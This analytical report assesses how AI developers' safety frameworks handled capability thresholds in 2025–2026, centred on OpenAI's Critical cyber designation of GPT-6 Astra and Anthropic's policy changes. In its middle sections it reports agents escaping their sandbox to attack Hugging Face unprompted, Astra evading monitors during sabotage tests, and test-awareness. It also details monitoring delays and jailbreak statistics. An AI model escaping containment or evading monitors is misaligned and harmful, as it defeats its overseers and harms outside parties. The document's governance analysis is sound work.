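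OpenAI took the opposite approach in 2023, defining four levels in each domain from the start. If a model had jumped from Medium to Critical, OpenAI could not have developed it further unless safeguards reduced its risk to High or below. OpenAI called its own definitions speculative, and it has since rewritten several of them. This is a drawback of defining levels early, but even a rough definition gives evaluators something to test for. Specifying the safeguards in advance is much harder, and OpenAI had still not done so for Critical in 2025.

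The EU's rule requires signatories to define at least one risk tier that their models have not reached, but a new model could jump past that tier. The company would then have to define the next tier after the model already existed, when the company had a commercial reason to set the threshold just above it. Requiring two unreached tiers, each with its safeguards described, would cover a model that skipped one.

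## Whether the spacing has held in practice

In the five main threshold events between May 2025 and September 2026, no developer reported a model that skipped a level. But developers had anywhere from several months to a few days of warning, and OpenAI was still writing some of its security requirements when it found that a model might have reached OpenAI's highest level.

### Four events before Astra

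Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. Its earlier models had needed only ASL-2. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, because it had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons but could no longer rule that out.

Anthropic had been preparing for at least seven months. In October 2024, it published a plan with four layers of protection against misuse. The company would vet customers who needed looser restrictions, use classifiers (AI models that sort text) to block dangerous requests and answers, review conversations more thoroughly afterwards, and respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions.

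About a week before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. The earlier wording excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, and such people are hard for any company to stop. Still, a developer that can't meet a standard in time can change it.

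OpenAI also had months of warning in biology. In February 2025 it considered its models close to being able to help novices, though in April it still placed o3 below High. In June it described how it would strengthen safeguards, expand testing, work with outside experts and add security controls. In July it treated ChatGPT agent as High, again as a precaution. The work on safeguards therefore began before the designation, as OpenAI's framework requires.

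The warning was shorter in cybersecurity. The hacking scores of OpenAI's models jumped in November 2025, and within about three months, on February 5, 2026, OpenAI made a third precautionary decision and treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. Its cyber protections combine the model's own refusals, classifiers, and later detection of abuse. OpenAI used the time at High to improve on the first version of these safeguards, and reports that it strengthened them with every launch after February. With GPT-5.6, for example, it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity.

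Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for Claude Mythos Preview to cross. Outsiders had little warning of the jump in cyber capability, since Opus 4.6 had never finished AISI's simulated network attack. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners from April 7. Nine weeks later, it released the stronger Mythos 5 to the public as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed hacking requests to an older model. The restricted access gave Anthropic time to prepare a version it was willing to release.

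### The Critical designation of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had assessed Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Its tests of Astra in early August gave much stronger results within a few days, and on the night of August 6 it concluded that it could not rule out Critical. OpenAI announced this the next day, made the formal designation 25 days later, on September 1, and released the model on September 3.

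The designation drew partly on expert-led assessments in which Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The published examples cover only one of each, but OpenAI's definition of Critical requires such exploits in "many" hardened systems. Extending the finding to "many" therefore relies on OpenAI's judgment or on evidence it hasn't published.

The framework in force was still the April 2025 edition. The table compares its provisions for Critical models with what OpenAI did.

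| Framework of April 2025 | OpenAI's actions in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | Paused Astra work that fell short of new controls, continued smaller-scale work under stricter ones, and held back its largest reinforcement learning run until August 28 |
| Add safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release | Encrypted checkpoints, isolated risky work, monitored all use of Astra with tools, and required alignment tests before internal use |
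| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation) | Announced on August 18 that it would extend the framework, then designated Astra under the existing one |
| Sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before deployment | Judged the safeguards sufficient and limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first |

OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra. On August 18, OpenAI reported that a significant number of workloads were still on hold, while others had met the new requirements and resumed. It had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, but it links that pause to a separate incident in July that did not involve Astra. OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

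OpenAI did more than it had for models at High but did not halt completely, and whether this complied with its framework is debatable. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had described its safeguards by the time it designated Astra. On that reading, the formal designation never triggered a halt. But the framework also calls for extreme caution and additional safeguards when OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, and by August 7 OpenAI clearly considered this possible. It defined some of the stronger requirements for its research systems only after the July incident, about 15 months after publishing the halt rule. The framework leaves the decision to OpenAI's leaders and board, so outsiders can't settle the question.

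The safeguards against misuse had improved considerably. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That refusal rate would not be enough on its own, because an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success in eight tries if attempts were independent. OpenAI also used classifiers and stricter rules for high-risk accounts. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could mistakenly stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

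OpenAI also had to guard against harmful actions by the model. It aims to have its monitoring system issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even if everything works as planned, a model could keep operating for an hour after the system first detects a problem, and an automated network attack can do a lot of damage in that time. The monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

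Astra's abilities also weakened this safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it sometimes evaded internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. However, Astra seemed less inclined to misbehave. In tests modeled on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to reach forbidden systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a model that shows no failures in testing may still be unreliable in other settings, partly because it may recognize that it is being tested.

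### The distance between High and Critical

OpenAI's two cyber designations came 208 days apart, about as long as Mythos Preview's estimated seven-month lead over the cyber trend. If one generation can gain that much, the successor to a model that barely qualifies as High could be at or near Critical.

However, 208 days is a poor measure of how far apart the two levels are. GPT-5.3-Codex may not have reached High in February, in which case the true gap was shorter. The gap is also shorter, at 183 days, if it is measured to August 7, when OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical. But if Astra was ahead of trend, ordinary progress would have taken longer to reach Critical. For example, if Astra was four months ahead, the levels were about 11 months of ordinary progress apart. Nobody has published the data needed to make these corrections.

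The comparison is also limited because Mythos Preview came from a different developer, and Epoch measured its lead with benchmarks, while OpenAI defines its levels in words. One interval between two designations is not enough to establish how long such intervals usually are.

The spacing still helped OpenAI. It had six months and several launches at High in which to build and test cyber filters before it needed stronger ones. It had much less warning of Critical. GPT-5.6 Sol was at High, and OpenAI had published no alert level between High and Critical that might have shown how close the next model was. OpenAI had time to improve its existing safeguards, but it had to pause work to finish the new ones.

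In biology, the levels have been further apart. Anthropic applied ASL-3 in May 2025, and 16 months later it still judged Opus 5.5 below CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. Slower progress in biology could explain this, but so could a wider gap between the definitions.

### Safeguards that arrive after the capability

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, warn that capabilities may improve before adequate safeguards exist. They want developers to specify safeguards in advance and commit to pausing if they can't put them in place. Most frameworks instead promise to develop safeguards later, as OpenAI's did for its Critical capability level.

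OpenAI could have anticipated some of the remedies for the weaknesses that the July incident exposed in its research systems. Encrypted weights, isolated test environments and monitoring of every run that uses tools don't depend on the details of Astra. The 2025 framework had already warned that models at High in cybersecurity might, if they could also act alone for long periods, bypass the sandboxes (isolated environments) and monitoring meant to contain them. Still, earlier planning had missed the weaknesses, which partly supports the argument that a developer can't design good safeguards for a model that doesn't yet exist.

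The SaferAI study is limited because it rated documents, and a company may be better prepared than its policy suggests. Anthropic's work before ASL-3 shows that a developer can prepare in advance, at least for a danger it expects. Astra is stronger evidence for SaferAI's view, since the Critical level had been in OpenAI's framework for years and the safeguards still weren't ready.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

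Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments over time without clear justification. Critics make a similar objection to Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, although Anthropic explained some of the problems that led to it.

Anthropic's tests could not locate the thresholds precisely. In a review of its policy's first year, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the 6-fold buffer the policy called for. It had relied on observations and rough predictions instead. Some tests had also lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then rising fairly smoothly with scale, but it warned that it might need numerical predictions later. It published the review in October 2024, a month after OpenAI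 released o1-preview.

By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research. It judged Opus 4.6 below the threshold, but the decision relied more on subjective assessment than it wanted. It had therefore promised a report on sabotage risk for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This is sensible because the extra scrutiny no longer depends on such a difficult judgment.

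The rewrite also removed Anthropic's unconditional promise to pause. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Amodei answered Calvin with examples of costly safety decisions, including the delay of Mythos.

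The Mythos decision supports Amodei, but outsiders can't enforce a pause that a developer is merely free to make. The difficulty of judging thresholds doesn't justify dropping the promise either, because a developer that can't tell whether a model is dangerous has more reason to stop and find out.

Anthropic's better argument is that a company that pauses while less careful rivals continue may lose influence without making the world safer. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem", in which the total risk depends on several developers. But every company can make the same argument, and Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards.

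### Precaution as a substitute for a buffer

Three of the five events involved precautionary designations, which can partly serve as a safety buffer. Suppose evaluators can estimate a model's capabilities only to within three months of progress. A developer that acts as soon as the model could plausibly have reached the threshold protects itself against that error without knowing exactly where the threshold lies.

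Precaution can begin only when someone tests the model. If one model is six months of progress below the threshold and the next is two months above it, the first test gives no reason for precaution, and the second model is already dangerous when its test begins. Precaution helps when a result is ambiguous, but handling a jump between two tests still requires more frequent testing or a wider buffer.

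Precaution is also more disruptive at higher levels, so the incentive to wait for proof is strongest where a mistake would do the most harm. When OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, it needed safeguards it had been preparing for months. If it had designated Astra as Critical on August 7, its framework might have required a complete halt. OpenAI applied many of the stricter controls immediately but waited 25 days to make the designation.

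### Restricted release and internal risk

A restricted release limits who can misuse a model and gives defenders time to fix their software. These benefits fade as other companies catch up. Mathur reports that Amodei believes the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones.

OpenAI's framework allows it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition limits a race to the bottom, but a competitor's decision could still lead OpenAI to weaken its safeguards.

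A restricted release does not protect against what a model does inside the company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the models in the July incident got past their isolation and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. No customer was involved, so tighter customer access rules would have made no difference.

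OpenAI believes the safeguards already in its public products would have prevented the incident. But it had reduced safeguards for the test, and at the time it did not monitor every internal run that used tools.

This problem is hard to avoid in dangerous-capability evaluations because evaluators often reduce a model's refusals to measure its full ability. They may therefore discover a large jump when the model has the fewest restrictions. Isolation and monitoring need to be strong enough for a model that does much better than evaluators expect. OpenAI applied this lesson to Astra by isolating its tests and recommending security controls to outside testers.

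The written rules may leave gaps. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misaligned behavior before "large-scale internal deployment" of models rated High in cybersecurity, but that phrase might not cover running an evaluation. Calvin objects that a separate Anthropic compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

### A tripwire based on completed attacks

A shared test could reduce the need for these judgments. One possible cyber tripwire would require action once a model completes a full attack on a cyber range. Anterola and colleagues propose common thresholds that use AISI's 32-step network as evidence of capability. They consider it the best public proxy for the long, autonomous attacks that companies describe in their frameworks, but not a direct estimate of criminals' success.

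The 2026 results suggest such a tripwire could be useful. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, released in April, completed the attack in AISI's tests. Testing GPT-5.5 at its release would have alerted OpenAI about three months before it concluded that Astra might be Critical. The same tripwire would have given Anthropic no warning before Mythos Preview, because Opus 4.6 never completed the attack. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps, so it would have triggered an alert set at half the steps, but that threshold is easy to choose in hindsight.

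A rule also has to specify how many attempts the model gets. If one success in ten attempts triggers action, a model with a 10% success rate will trigger it about 65% of the time.

AISI's test starts with the model already inside the network, but a real attacker first has to get in. Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance of initial access (p) from two possible routes, phishing and exploiting a vulnerability:

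p = 1 − (1 − chance that phishing works) × (1 − chance that the exploit works)

If phishing works 20% of the time and the exploit 30%, an attacker who tries both gets in 44% of the time. A model that completes 60% of attacks from inside would then succeed in about 26% of whole attacks, not accounting for active defenders. A completed range attack is therefore better used as a trigger for closer examination than as proof that a model is Critical. Evaluators would also need harder ranges as models improve.

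### Decisions from October to December 2026

OpenAI kept changing its practices before it published a new Preparedness Framework. In late September, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper described a framework for these practices as still in progress. OpenAI's newsroom page, *Safety*, lists posts from October 7 to November 9, none of which is a new edition of the Preparedness Framework.

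OpenAI agreed to give outsiders more opportunity to check its safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to internal models and systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The evaluators could find a problem before release, but they don't decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

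Anthropic also made its forecast-based decision about its threshold for automated AI research in this period. Zinner traces the decision through the company's filings for its stock market listing. Anthropic wrote in an earlier version of the prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amendment on November 10 that it had. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

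Here Anthropic acted before it judged that any current model had crossed the threshold, which is the opposite of an overshoot. The decision also matters for the spacing of other levels, because if progress doubles in speed, two levels that are seven months apart at the old rate will be separated by only three and a half.

Anthropic also postponed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei described the delay as a proactive step to meet a higher standard, not a response to an incident. Some safeguards were ahead of schedule. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its biological weapons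 filters on October 6, almost three months before its deadline.

Altman and Brockman's proposal that companies prove their safeguards before passing each capability limit would need a shared measure of capability. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI suggests relying partly on perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text, and focusing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor the model. Perplexity has the same weakness as the prediction loss in Anthropic's first policy. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies.
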